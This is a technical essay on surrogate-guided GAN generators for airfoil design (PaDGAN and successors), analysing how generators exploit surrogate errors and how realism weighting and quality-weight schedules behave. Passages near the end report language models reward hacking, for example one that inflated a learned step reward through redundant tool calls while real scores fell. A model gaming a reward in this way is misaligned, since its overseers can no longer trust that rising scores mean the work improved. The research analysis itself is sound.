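Yu and colleagues' loss penalises predicted lift above the requested value as much as predicted lift below it, so the generator has no reason to keep raising the prediction. It can still settle on designs that appear to meet the request only because of the surrogate's error. Yu and colleagues also use the same surrogates after training to filter out designs that miss the request, so the filter cannot detect errors it shares with the loss. Their checks against the original aerodynamic program are the better safeguard, and these mostly agreed with the surrogates.

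### Plain gradient ascent on the Branin function

Yao and colleagues measured what happens when gradient ascent follows a surrogate with nothing to keep it near the data. One task was to maximise the Branin function, a standard two-variable test problem whose true values are known, so the final designs could be scored exactly. They sampled 1,000 points from a square, removed the best-scoring fifth and trained a neural network as the surrogate on the other 800, the best of which scored −13.0. Each optimiser could evaluate 2,048 designs with the surrogate and then proposed the one with the highest prediction.

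The proposal from gradient ascent had an average true score of −245.1 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 81.3. For scale, the lowest value anywhere in the square is about −308. Other designs from the same searches did better:

| Design | Average true score |
|---|---|
| Best in the dataset | −13.0 |
| Highest prediction | −245.1 |
| Best of the 128 highest predictions | −115.3 |
| 90th percentile by prediction | −94.4 |

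The design at the 90th percentile, ranked about 205th out of 2,048, scored better on average than the surrogate's first choice and better than the best of the top 128. Near the top of the ranking, designs with higher predictions tended to be worse, as expected when a search selects for overestimates.

Removing the best fifth of the data made the task harder because the surrogate had no examples from the most promising regions. But anyone searching for designs better than all existing ones has a similar gap in their data. The search method also mattered. With the same type of surrogate, the evolutionary method CMA-ES scored −8.6 and Bayesian optimisation scored −11.0, and both beat the dataset.

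Branin was an extreme case. The first choice from gradient ascent scored below the dataset's best design on seven of Yao and colleagues' eight tasks, but in several of these the gap was small. On a DNA-binding task, for example, it scored 0.429 and the dataset's best design scored 0.439. On the eighth task, choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it averaged 0.86 against −0.19, though with wide variation. The search could change only the dose in that task, not the patient's characteristics, so it had much less room to move away from the data.

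### When the quality gradient opposes the discriminator's

A GAN generator has some protection that plain gradient ascent lacks, because the discriminator's gradient tends to pull designs back towards the data. The generator's update follows a weighted sum of this gradient and the quality gradient. Suppose a design has two shape parameters, the discriminator's gradient is (1, 0), and the quality gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). With equal weights the sum is (0.2, 0.6), so the design still becomes more realistic, but at a fifth of the rate it would with the discriminator alone. If the weight on quality doubles, the sum becomes (−0.6, 1.2), and each step makes the design less realistic.

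Such opposition is likely late in training, because the discriminator scores designs higher where real designs are common relative to generated ones, while the surrogate's largest overestimates tend to occur where real designs are rare. Opposition can also occur when the surrogate is accurate. In Chen and Ahmed's ring-shaped test problem, the true quality peaks lie just outside the data, so even an exact quality gradient opposes the discriminator.

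The conflict can also produce a cycle, because the discriminator keeps learning and the surrogate does not:

1. The quality loss draws generated designs towards a region that the surrogate overestimates.
2. The discriminator learns to reject designs there, and its gradient moves the generator away.
3. With few generated designs left in the region, the discriminator gets little further training on it, and its rejection may weaken.
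4. The surrogate's overestimate is unchanged, so the quality loss draws the generator back.

During this cycle, the GAN loss would rise as the quality loss falls, and vice versa. The cycle is deduced from how the networks interact, and neither PaDGAN paper measures it. Losses can also oscillate in ordinary GANs, so oscillation is only weak evidence of a surrogate problem.

### What a practitioner would see

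The clearest sign of the problem is that predicted quality rises while simulated quality falls. The quality loss contains only the prediction, so it will improve even as the designs get worse. Detecting the problem requires simulating a sample of generated designs from time to time. For airfoils, this takes little time. At the speed that Sharpe and Hansman measured for XFOIL, simulating 100 designs takes about 2.5 seconds, so 20 checks during a training run would add less than a minute. With a flow solver 1,000 times slower, each check would take about 42 minutes and all 20 about 14 hours, which may still be worthwhile for an expensive project.

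Counting failed simulations separately helps show why simulated quality has fallen. If failures enter the average as zeros, it can fall because more outlines cross themselves or because valid airfoils perform worse than predicted. A high failure rate together with D(x) near zero suggests that the generator never learned to make realistic designs, which points to early misguidance. Valid, realistic-looking airfoils that fall well short of their predictions point to late exploitation. Predicted quality may rise in both cases, because the generator follows the surrogate's slope even when that slope is wrong.

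Loss of variety is harder to interpret. In their two-dimensional tests, Chen and Ahmed trained a GAN with a linear quality loss and no reward for variety. These tests used the exact quality function, so there was no surrogate error. The first had six equally good peaks:

| Model | Average quality | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 0.58 | −69.1 |
| GAN with linear quality loss | 0.91 | −152.2 |
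| PaDGAN | 0.70 | −57.2 |

The diversity score is the average log determinant of the similarity matrix for small random groups of designs, and values closer to zero mean more variety. The linear loss produced the highest quality, but its designs gathered around only one of the six peaks. A loss that repeatedly rewards the best design can therefore be enough to make a generator lose variety. If a surrogate replaced the exact function, the designs could gather around a peak that the exact function does not have.

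PaDGAN's variety term resists this kind of collapse. As two designs become identical, det K approaches zero and the loss grows without limit. But the term measures only how far apart the designs are, so a batch can have a good diversity score even when it is spread across a region where the surrogate overestimates every design.

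## What does multiplying quality by the discriminator's output do to the generator's gradient?

The first of the two fixes that Chen and Ahmed proposed replaces the surrogate's prediction in the quality loss with

$$q(x)=D(x)\,q'(x)$$

Multiplying predicted quality by the discriminator's output, D(x), is meant to make the surrogate's predictions count for less when a design looks less real. An airfoil with a predicted quality of 0.9 scores 0.45 if D(x) is 0.5, but only 0.009 if D(x) is 0.01.

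The generator's updates depend on the slope of the loss, though, not on the amount of credit, so whether less credit also reduces the surrogate's influence depends on the form of the quality loss. The algebra below is deduced from the published formulas and is not a result that Chen and Ahmed report. It supports their reasoning for a loss that rewards average quality directly. With the DPP loss, which they used, the surrogate's contribution to the gradient keeps its full strength, and the weight adds a separate term that favors realism.

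### With a linear quality loss

A linear quality loss rewards the average of q(x) over the batch. By the product rule, it pushes each design in the direction

$$\nabla q = D\,\nabla q' + q'\,\nabla D$$

The first part of the gradient is the surrogate's slope multiplied by D. At D = 0.01, the slope has 1% of its unweighted strength, so an arbitrary slope at a badly formed airfoil does little harm. As the design looks more realistic, D rises and so does the slope's influence. In effect, each design has its own schedule for the surrogate's influence, which was the purpose of the fix.

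The second part pushes the design towards a higher D, with a strength that depends on the predicted quality q′. The surrogate's errors therefore still have some effect, but a fairly benign one, because an unrealistic design that the surrogate overrates gets a stronger push towards the data than one that it underrates.

The linear version has two drawbacks. First, when a generator matches its data well, the ideal D is 1/2, so even a perfectly realistic design keeps only half of its quality gradient. A user who wants the original strength has to double the weight of the loss. Second, early in training, where D is close to zero, its slope is usually small as well, so the whole quality loss contributes almost no gradient. The generator then depends on the GAN loss, but the original form, log(1 − D), is also nearly flat there. The linear version therefore works best with the alternative GAN loss,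 which maximises log D.

### With the DPP loss

The DPP loss depends on quality only through the sum of log q(x) over the batch, as its decomposition into variety and quality showed. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log q = log D + log q′, and the push on each design is proportional to

$$\frac{\nabla q}{q}=\frac{\nabla q'}{q'}+\frac{\nabla D}{D}$$

The first part no longer contains D. Doubling q′ doubles the product Dq′ whether D is 0.01 or 1, so a design that looks entirely fake gets the same gradient from the surrogate as it would without the weight.

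Everything that the weight contributes comes from the second part, which exists only if the training software traces the slope of the loss back through D. Programmers sometimes block this and treat a factor as a fixed number, which they call stopping the gradient. The four combinations behave differently:

| Quality loss | Slope traced through D | D treated as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | D∇q′ + q′∇D | D∇q′ |
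| DPP (logarithmic) | ∇q′/q′ + ∇D/D | ∇q′/q′ |

With a linear loss, a constant D acts only as a trust weight, shrinking the surrogate's slope. With the DPP loss, a constant D changes the loss value but not the generator's gradient.

### One design worked through

Suppose an unrealistic design has a single shape parameter. The surrogate predicts a quality of 0.9 with a slope of 3, and the discriminator gives D = 0.01 with a slope of 0.05. The design later reaches D = 0.5 with the same predicted quality and surrogate slope. To compare the realism parts of the gradient too, we assume that the discriminator's raw score, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, has the same slope at both points. The slope of D is then 1.26 when D = 0.5.

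| Part of the push | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear loss: surrogate, D∇q′ | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Linear loss: realism, q′∇D | 0.045 | 1.14 |
| DPP loss: surrogate, ∇q′/q′ | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| DPP loss: realism, ∇D/D | 5 | 2.53 |

These figures leave out the weights that multiply each loss. Under the linear loss, the surrogate's part of the gradient grows fiftyfold as the design becomes more realistic. Under the DPP loss, the surrogate's part stays at 3.33 while the realism part falls from 5 to about 2.5.

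At any one point, the two losses push this design in the same direction, because the DPP push is the linear push divided by q. At D = 0.01, for example, the two parts are in the ratio 2 to 3 under both losses. The weight therefore still turns the quality gradient towards realism under the DPP loss, but the logarithm removes the reduction in size. Size matters because the generator adds this push to the GAN term and to the pushes from all the other designs in the batch.

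The difference shows up when the surrogate's slope is wrong. Suppose moving towards the data means increasing the parameter, but the surrogate's slope is −3. The DPP push is −3.33 + 5 = 1.67, so the realism part outweighs the error and the design still moves towards the data. If the slope is −6, the sum is −6.67 + 5 = −1.67, and the quality loss moves the design away from the data. The linear push is also negative then, but only −0.015.

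The GAN term then has to correct the error. With the original GAN loss, its pull on this design is about 0.05. At a weight of 0.8, the linear quality loss contributes −0.012, so the design still moves towards the data, but the DPP loss contributes −1.33, so the design moves away. With the alternative GAN loss, the pull is 5, and the design moves towards the data under either quality loss. Realism weighting protects the generator under the linear loss by making the surrogate's slope small, while under the DPP loss it works as long as the discriminator's slope is steep enough to outweigh the surrogate's.

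The surrogate's part of the gradient can be large for designs with extreme predictions. *PcDGAN* (Heyrani Nobari, Chen and Ahmed, 2021) trained a generator to produce airfoils with a requested lift-to-drag ratio. It used the same realism weight, "so as to promote GAN stability", but its q′ measures how close the predicted performance is to the request. Performance runs from 0 to 1, and when the prediction misses the request by ε, the score is −ln(ε)/4.7 for ε above about 0.015. They chose this shape so that the score's slope would grow as a design approaches the request.

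The DPP loss partly undoes that choice because it divides the score's slope by the score. This leaves the slope of ε multiplied by 1/(ε|ln ε|), a factor of 4.3 for a miss of ε = 0.1, 2.9 for 0.5 and 10.5 for 0.9. If the surrogate's arbitrary prediction for an unrealistic airfoil is far from the request, the generator can therefore receive a very large gradient, and the realism weight does not reduce it.

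### A second helping of the GAN loss

Putting q = Dq′ into the DPP loss, with its weight γ₁, adds exactly one term to the generator's objective:

$$2\gamma_0\gamma_1\cdot\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j=1}^{|B|}-\log D(x_j)$$

This is the average of −log D over the generated batch, the same quantity that the alternative GAN loss minimises. The published airfoil settings give it a substantial weight:

| Model | γ₀ | γ₁ | Weight of the added term |
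|---|---|---|---|
| PaDGAN | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| MO-PaDGAN | 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| PcDGAN | 3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

If γ₁ follows an escalating schedule, these are the values at the end of training, and the added term starts at zero, like the rest of the quality loss.

PcDGAN's GAN term for the generator is already an average of −log D, so the realism weight only raises that term's coefficient from 1 to 3.4. Training without the realism weight but with the GAN term multiplied by 3.4 would give the same generator gradient.

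The optimiser makes the realism weight look even less like a trust weight. Chen and Ahmed trained their networks with Adam, which rescales its steps so that multiplying the whole loss by a constant makes little difference. With Adam, PcDGAN's objective is nearly equivalent to cutting only γ₁, from 0.4 to about 0.12. If PaDGAN used the alternative GAN loss, its realism weight would amount to cutting γ₁ from 0.2 to about 0.11. Either change reduces the surrogate's influence relative to the discriminator's by the same factor for every design, realistic or not. A fair test of realism weighting with the DPP loss would therefore compare it with a run that has no realism weight and a smaller γ₁.

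The added term has a larger effect if the generator uses the original GAN loss, log(1 − D), the form given in the PaDGAN and MO-PaDGAN papers. At D = 0.01, that loss has a slope of only 0.01 with respect to the discriminator's raw score. PaDGAN's added term has a slope of 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, which brings the total to 0.80. This makes the pull towards realism 80 times stronger at the point in training where it is otherwise weakest, enough to offset the surrogate gradient's nearly eightyfold advantage in the earlier example. Realism weighting could therefore make training considerably more stable without reducing the surrogate's push.

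A formula in *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) helps to show what the combined loss aims at. For an ideal discriminator D*, the original and alternative losses for a single design x add up to

$$\log\big(1-D^*(x)\big)-\log D^*(x)=\log p_g(x)-\log p_{data}(x)$$

The right-hand side, averaged over the generated designs, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of those designs from the data. It is large when the generator puts many designs where real ones are rare, so reducing it is a reasonable way to keep designs near the surrogate's training data. This formula weights the two losses equally, and PaDGAN's 0.8 is close to that.

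A larger weight on the added term is not necessarily better. The same review describes the alternative loss as a heuristic with unstable numerical gradients. Taken alone, with an ideal discriminator, this loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, plus terms that do not help the generator. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also measures how far apart the generated and real designs are, so subtracting it rewards a larger gap. The original GAN loss adds the same divergence with a positive sign, which leaves the total positive at PaDGAN's weight of 0.8 but negative at MO-PaDGAN's 2.0. The Kullback–Leibler part still pulls the generator towards the data, but a stronger realism weight brings back some of the instability it was meant to reduce.

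### Where the code could change the result

This analysis assumes that the software computes the logarithm of the determinant accurately. Chen and Ahmed write the DPP loss as a sum of the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues, and programmers often replace very small eigenvalues with a fixed minimum to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. That minimum is a constant with zero gradient, so a replaced eigenvalue contributes nothing to the generator's update.

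Realism weighting makes such small values likely. A design's diagonal entry in the matrix is its quality raised to the power 2γ₀, so a D of 0.01 multiplies that entry by 10⁻⁸ when γ₀ is 2 and by 10⁻²⁰ when γ₀ is 5. Single-precision arithmetic resolves eigenvalues only to about 10⁻⁷ of the largest one. In a batch that mixes realistic airfoils with very unrealistic ones, the eigenvalues associated with the unrealistic ones could fall below the minimum or be lost to rounding error.

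With a fixed minimum eigenvalue, the weight would suppress the surrogate's gradient on unrealistic designs after all. It would also remove the added gradient towards realism and the reward for variety on those designs, leaving only the GAN term to improve them. How the code limits eigenvalues and whether it stops the gradient through D can each reverse the conclusions above, so both are worth checking before reusing the method.

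### What D(x) measures

Even where the weight does shrink the surrogate's part, it helps only if D is low where the surrogate is wrong. The ideal value, p_data/(p_data + p_g), depends on the current generator as well as the data. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) derives it one design at a time, by finding the D that maximises p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D), and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls the ideal discriminator "a local density-ratio object". The surrogate's reliability depends mainly on how many training designs lie nearby, which relates to p_data alone. The ratio can rank designs quite differently:

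| Density of real designs | Density of generated designs | Ideal D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.91 |

The data supports the first two designs equally well, but the first gets a fifth of the weight because the generator produces too many like it. The third has a thousandth of the support and gets the highest weight, because the generator produces even fewer such designs than the dataset contains.

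In practice, D's dependence on the generator does less harm than this table suggests. Early in training, the generator mostly produces shapes that never occur in the data. For these shapes, p_data and the ideal D are both close to zero, whatever the value of p_g. Later, a generator that exploits one of the surrogate's overestimates will concentrate its designs in a small region. This raises p_g there and lowers D, whereas a fixed measure of data density would not change.

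The discriminator is also a neural network and can extrapolate badly. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the ideal discriminator need not be defined where neither real nor generated designs occur. But the generator's designs fall outside that region by definition, and the discriminator trains on a fresh batch of them at every step. This gives it an advantage over the surrogate, which stays fixed and is never trained on them.

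### When the generator matches the data

If the generator matched the data exactly, the ideal D would have zero slope, and the DPP version of the weight would have no effect. The linear version would halve the surrogate's gradient everywhere, including where the surrogate is least accurate. In the molecule dataset described earlier, the surrogate was far less accurate on molecules with rings, but if the generator produced molecules with and without rings in the right proportions, the discriminator would have no basis for weighting the two kinds differently.

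However, a generator that matches the data needs less protection from surrogate errors, because a held-out test then fairly measures the surrogate's average error on the generated designs. The quality loss also prevents an exact match, because it is meant to make good designs more common than they are in the data. The discriminator can detect that shift, so its output D still carries some information while the shift lasts.

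The discriminator's output, D, does not estimate the surrogate's error. The discriminator never receives a simulated performance, so D cannot account for the surrogate being less accurate on some kinds of realistic airfoil than on others. D may also be low for an unfamiliar design that the surrogate predicts well. In PcDGAN, the discriminator also receives the requested performance, so D reflects both how realistic a design is and how well it fits that request. An ordinary airfoil can get a low D if real airfoils with the requested performance look different.

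Using D as the weight requires no extra model or evaluation, because a GAN already contains a discriminator and runs it on every generated design. Chen and Ahmed propose the weight as a heuristic, and a rough association between low D and large surrogate error is enough to make it useful.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The best evidence on how well discriminators measure realism comes from images. In *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2022) looked for short paths between two generated images that pass only through realistic ones. They added a penalty of λ/(D + ε) to the length of a path, where ε is a small constant, so that stretches with a low D added more to the length. On a two-dimensional spiral of data, the penalty made paths follow the spiral instead of cutting across the empty space between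 its arms. On faces, the penalty gave sharper images than the same search without it.

The scores were much less dependable. For faces, Petzka and colleagues used a pretrained network and rescaled its discriminator's open-ended score to between 0 and 1. The scores of real and generated faces overlapped heavily, even though people could often tell them apart easily. Further training helped the discriminator separate the two groups, but it was still "not always reliable on single images", because tiny changes to the generator's input could move the score across much of its range while the face looked the same. When Petzka and colleagues instead trained only the discriminator further, it gave higher scores to brightly lit images, which biased the paths towards white people.

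These results apply only indirectly to the D in PaDGAN, because a discriminator with an open-ended score doesn't output a calibrated probability. Part of the instability also comes from the size of the images. Petzka and colleagues calculate that for an image with about 3.1 million values, changing each by 0.0564 can move the score by 100, even though the training method limits how steep the score can be. The possible change grows with the square root of the number of values, so the same calculation gives about 1.1 for an airfoil with 384 coordinates. But an ordinary discriminator has no such limit on its steepness, so the smaller number is little reassurance for airfoil designers.

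The two quality losses are sensitive to different errors in D. If the discriminator's output is ten times too low throughout some region, the linear loss gives the surrogate a tenth of the influence it should have there. The DPP loss is unaffected, because multiplying D by a constant only adds a constant to log D and leaves its slope unchanged. Petzka and colleagues make the related argument that their own method needs useful gradients more than meaningful scores. But errors in the slope of log D carry over in full to the DPP loss's gradient, and a score that jumps when the design barely changes produces such errors. Averaging over a batch will cancel some of them, provided that they differ from one design to the next.

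### The cost to novel designs

A discriminator learns to reject shapes that do not occur in the data, including the novel ones that designers want. This conflict is clearest in the ring-shaped test problem, where the best designs lie just outside the data and an ideal discriminator gives them D = 0. Under the linear loss, their weighted quality would be zero. Under the DPP loss, log D would fall without limit at the edge of the data, so the generator could never cross it. The test problem did not need the weight, however, because it used the exact quality function.

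In practice the discriminator is smooth, so D usually declines gradually outside the data, and the weight penalizes novel designs without ruling them out. The weighted quality Dq′ is a product, so if D halves from 0.5 to 0.25, the predicted quality q′ must double to keep it unchanged. In the airfoil dataset that Heyrani Nobari and colleagues describe, the scaled lift-to-drag ratio averages 0.45 and cannot exceed 1. If a model uses this ratio as q′, as PaDGAN does, an average airfoil can improve by a factor of 2.2 at most, so its D can fall from 0.5 to about 0.22 before the weighted quality must decrease. The GAN term also penalizes novelty, while the reward for variety encourages it.

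With this balance, MO-PaDGAN could still produce new shapes. Chen and Ahmed's optimised airfoils were generally further from their nearest neighbours in the dataset than those from a plain GAN or from two conventional ways of describing airfoils. The comparison did not vary the realism weight, so it does not show how much the weight reduced novelty. Some loss of novelty is appropriate when the only evidence for a new design's performance comes from a surrogate with no data nearby, but a designer who can simulate such shapes during training has no reason to accept it.

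## What does raising the quality weight gradually during training do?

Chen and Ahmed's second fix gradually raises the weight of the DPP loss during training. This keeps the surrogate's influence small while most generated designs are still unrealistic and, unlike the realism weight, it does so under the DPP loss too. But the schedule does not protect against the generator exploiting the surrogate's overestimates, because this is most likely at the end of training, when the weight is highest.

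### The schedule

Chen and Ahmed set the weight with the formula

$$\gamma_1=\gamma_1'\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^p$$

Here t is the current step, T is the planned number of training steps, and γ₁′ is the value the weight γ₁ reaches at step T. The weight rises in a straight line when the exponent p is 1. A larger p keeps it low for longer and makes it climb faster at the end. The table uses MO-PaDGAN's airfoil settings, γ₁′ = 0.2 and T = 10,000.

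| Step | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00625 |
| 9,000 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.118 |
| Average over training | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.033 |

The average weight is γ₁′/(p + 1), so p affects both the total amount of quality training and its timing. A run with p = 5 could be more stable than one with p = 1 simply because its average weight is a third as large.

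The PaDGAN and MO-PaDGAN papers give no value for p. For PcDGAN's airfoils, Heyrani Nobari and colleagues used p = 5, a final weight of 0.4 and 20,000 steps. With p = 5, the weight stays below 1% of its final value for the first 40% of training and does not reach half of it until 87% of the way through. They also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a fifth every 2,000 steps, so it had fallen to 17% of its initial value by the time the quality weight reached half its final value. They considered the weight schedule unnecessary for their synthetic examples, which used the exact performance formula instead of a surrogate.

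### Why it reduces the surrogate's early influence

The realism weight is inside the DPP loss's logarithm, so it becomes a separate term and leaves the surrogate's gradient at full strength. The schedule's γ₁ multiplies the whole DPP loss from outside the logarithm, so halving γ₁ halves the surrogate's gradient. Adam's rescaling does not undo this, because the GAN term keeps its full weight and the ratio between the two terms therefore changes.

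For the earlier unrealistic design with a badly wrong surrogate slope of −6, the quality loss at PaDGAN's full γ₁ of 0.2 pushes the design away from the data with a strength of 1.33, while the original GAN loss pulls it back with a strength of only 0.05. Under the schedule, the GAN loss's pull is stronger until γ₁ reaches about 0.0076. In a 10,000-step run, γ₁ reaches that value at about step 380 with p = 1, step 1,950 with p = 2 and step 5,200 with p = 5. After that step, the net push on any such designs the generator still produces is away from the data.

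A straight-line ramp therefore gives little protection in this example. A generator trained with the alternative GAN loss needs a schedule less, because that loss outweighs the quality loss here even when the quality loss is at full weight.

### What else the schedule delays

Because γ₁ multiplies the whole DPP loss, the schedule also nearly removes the realism weight's extra pull towards the data early in training. That pull comes from an added −log D term with a weight of 2γ₀γ₁, which in PaDGAN is 0.008 at step 1,000 with p = 2 and 0.8 at the end of training. For a design with D = 0.01 under the original GAN loss, the total slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score at step 1,000 is about 0.018, compared with 0.80 if γ₁ were constant. The realism weight therefore adds very little slope when the GAN loss is flattest and extra slope would help most. Its pull grows later in training,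 when it can still help keep the generator near the data.

The schedule also delays the reward for variety, even though this reward does not depend on the surrogate. If the generator collapses onto a few shapes early on, it gets little correction until γ₁ has risen. The delay has some justification, because the variety term pushes designs apart whether or not they look real. Anyone who wants variety from the start could gradually raise γ₀ from zero instead of γ₁, but this would still delay the realism weight.

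A more selective method scales only the surrogate's gradient. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) does something similar for an encoder that trains alongside a diffusion model. The diffusion model fits poorly early in training, so the method multiplies the gradient from the diffusion model to the encoder by a factor that rises along an S-shaped curve. The diffusion model receives the encoder's true output throughout.

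Applied to a generator, this would mean giving the surrogate the input

$$\tilde{x}=s\,x+(1-s)\,\bar{x}$$

where x̄ is a copy of the design x that the software treats as a constant, and s rises from 0 to 1. The two copies have the same value, so the surrogate's prediction does not change, but its gradient shrinks by the factor s. With γ₁ held constant, the discriminator's gradient and the variety reward would keep their full strength. In the language model, the diffusion model also improves during the warm-up. A frozen surrogate does not, so a delay helps only if the generated designs become more realistic.

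### What has to hold for the schedule to work

The weight γ₁ depends only on the step number, so it rises even if the generator stalls or collapses. The surrogate then gains influence over designs that are still unrealistic.

T matters most when p is large. With p = 5 and γ₁′ = 0.2, the weight at step 9,000 is 0.118 if T is 10,000 but only 0.0037 if T is 20,000. Stopping a run early can therefore remove most of its quality training. Continuing past T raises the weight above γ₁′ unless the code caps it.

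Choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of the network, can have the same effect as stopping early. Lee and colleagues trained their tailgate generators for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which came on average from epoch 611 for diffusion and 259 for flow matching. They used a constant quality weight, but with a ramp of p = 5, the weight at those epochs would have been 8.5% of its final value for diffusion and 0.1% for flow matching, so the chosen flow-matching model would have had almost no quality training.

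The schedule also can't fix instability that has another cause. *Design Target Achievement Index* (2022) applied MO-PaDGAN to bicycle frames, with goals that included low weight and small deflections. MO-PaDGAN maximises its scores, so the study first inverted these quantities. A deflection close to zero then produced an enormous score, and training became unstable. The study fixed this by using a bounded score, m/(m + p), where p is the frame's deflection or weight and m is the median in the dataset. Raising the quality weight gradually would only have delayed the effect of the enormous scores.

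Finally, the surrogate has to be reliable on designs that look real. It is more likely to be reliable on these than on random shapes, but surrogates can also make large errors on rare kinds of realistic design.

Some generators train without a ramp. *Range-GAN* kept the weight of its surrogate-based loss at 2.0 for all 50,000 steps, and the generator still learned to respond to the requested ranges. The generator produced codes of 256 numbers, and a separate network already trained on aeroplane shapes turned these codes into aeroplanes, including the generator's early mistakes.

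### Why it does not prevent late exploitation

At the last step, a generator trained with the schedule has the same objective as one trained with a constant weight of γ₁′, so the surrogate's overestimates are rewarded just as much. The schedule changes only the weight at earlier steps, though this can matter a great deal for a GAN. With p = 5, 47% of the total quality weight falls in the last tenth of training, compared with 19% for p = 1 and 10% for a constant weight.

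*Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) gives a formula that makes the role of the final weight explicit. It trains an image generator to match a pretrained teacher model while also raising a learned reward r(x), with a weight of β. The ideal generator then has the distribution

$$\tilde{p}(x)\propto p_{teacher}(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}$$

If β is 10 and the reward model overrates an image by 0.2, the ideal generator makes that image e² (about 7.4) times as common relative to correctly scored images. This factor depends on the final β, not on when the reward entered training. PaDGAN uses a different loss, but its ideal generator likewise depends on the final weight.

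Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested the opposite schedule, which lowers the weight of a learned reward during training. They trained a language model to edit film trailers with software tools. Three of the versions learned from a score for the finished work, and two of these also received a reward from another language model that judged each step. One of the two kept the weight of this reward at 0.5 for all 50 updates. The other kept it at 0.5 until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30 and left it there.

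With the fixed weight, the reward for individual steps kept rising while the scores for finished work and the share of completed tasks fell. The model had learned to reason excessively and make redundant tool calls. On the longest type of task, which involved sound design and transitions, the final scores were:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.152 |
| Finished work only | 0.201 |
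| With step reward, fixed weight | 0.239 |
| With step reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.293 |

On the other three types of task, the fixed weight did worse than rewarding only the finished work. Across all tasks, reducing the weight to zero gave the best score, 0.447, against 0.413 for rewarding only the finished work. These scores average four evaluations of each trained model, so they do not measure how much results would vary if training were repeated.

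The comparison does not imply that PaDGAN should start with a high quality weight. The editing model was already competent when training began, so the learned reward could be useful from the start, whereas a new airfoil generator produces shapes that the surrogate cannot score accurately. But the result is good evidence that a learned reward can help for a while and then do harm if its weight stays high. PaDGAN would lose its gains if its quality weight fell to zero, because nothing else in its loss rewards performance. A weight that rises and then falls to a moderate level would suit it better.

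Language models can also fail late in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained them for counselling and creative writing. With a reward model alone, the reward rose steadily while performance on separate benchmarks began to fall. Adding penalties that changed during training kept performance improving for much longer, and the final models beat the best performance reached with the reward model alone.

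*DualHeads* (2026) trained an image generator without the part of the loss that compares its images with reference images. The generator seemed to do well at first, but its reward fell to zero after about 900 steps. PaDGAN keeps its GAN term throughout training, which should make such a collapse less likely.

### Pretraining the generator first

A simpler schedule trains the generator without the quality loss until its designs look realistic, then switches the loss on. This lets an engineer inspect and simulate the designs before the surrogate influences them. PcDGAN's ramp is close to this schedule, because its quality weight is negligible for roughly the first 8,000 steps. However, switching the loss on changes the objective suddenly, so a short ramp after pretraining may still help.

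*Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* trains a generator to match the teacher for 1,500 iterations, then adds the reward for another 1,000 while keeping the matching term. The generator scored higher than earlier methods on several measures of image quality, but those methods differed from it in more than the timing of the reward.

*AdvDMD* (2026) applied reward models to an image generator that lacked the basic ability to make good images in the four steps it was limited to. The generator improved on whichever score it was trained to raise, but its images were blurred and had distorted colours.

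*Any Forcing* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a warm-up steadies adversarial training. It compared a video generator's training with and without 200 initial steps of direct supervision. Over the following 100 steps, the generator's loss rose sharply without the warm-up while the discriminator's fell quickly. With the warm-up, both changed more gradually. This supports learning realism first, but the experiment involved no surrogate, so it did not test raising a quality weight gradually.

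Engineers can also change the reward itself during training, rather than its weight. *FinPercep-RM* (2025), which trains generators to sharpen low-resolution photographs, starts with a simple, stable reward and later moves to reward models that are more sensitive to fine detail. The equivalent for airfoils would be to start with a crude but dependable performance model and switch to the detailed surrogate later.

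The longest possible delay is to leave the surrogate out of training and use it only to steer the finished generator. Lee and colleagues compared this with putting the surrogate in the training loss of their diffusion model. They measured hypervolume, which is larger when the best designs offer better combinations of low mass and low displacement. It averaged 1.188 with no surrogate, 1.231 with the surrogate in the training loss, 1.384 with steering after training and 1.401 with both. The gain from the training loss alone is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.1. The surrogate was also applied at different strengths in training and steering, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. The performance values came from the surrogate, so the results could favour designs that exploit its errors.

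### Raising the weight in response to measurements

A schedule can set γ₁ by the generator's progress instead of the step number. The signal that takes the least compute is the average of D over generated designs, but a value near 0.5 can mean either a good generator or a weak discriminator. For airfoils, simulation provides better signals: the share of designs that XFOIL can evaluate, and the average gap between predicted and simulated quality. Training could raise γ₁ while most designs are valid and the gap is small, and lower it when the gap grows. Unlike a ramp, this rule can respond if the generator starts exploiting surrogate errors late in training.

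A modest sample is enough to detect an average overestimate by the surrogate. If its errors on individual designs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average error over 100 designs has a standard error of 0.01, so an average overestimate of 0.05 would be easy to detect. With a solver much slower than XFOIL, the engineer would have to check less often, and the generator could drift a long way between checks.

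Two studies use rules of this kind in other fields. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) generates human movements and adjusts the weight of its adversarial loss between 0.01 and 0.05, raising it when the discriminator becomes too strong and lowering it when the discriminator's influence weakens. This gave better results than fixed weights of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, which often let one network dominate. The study did not test a timed ramp, so it is evidence only against constant weights.

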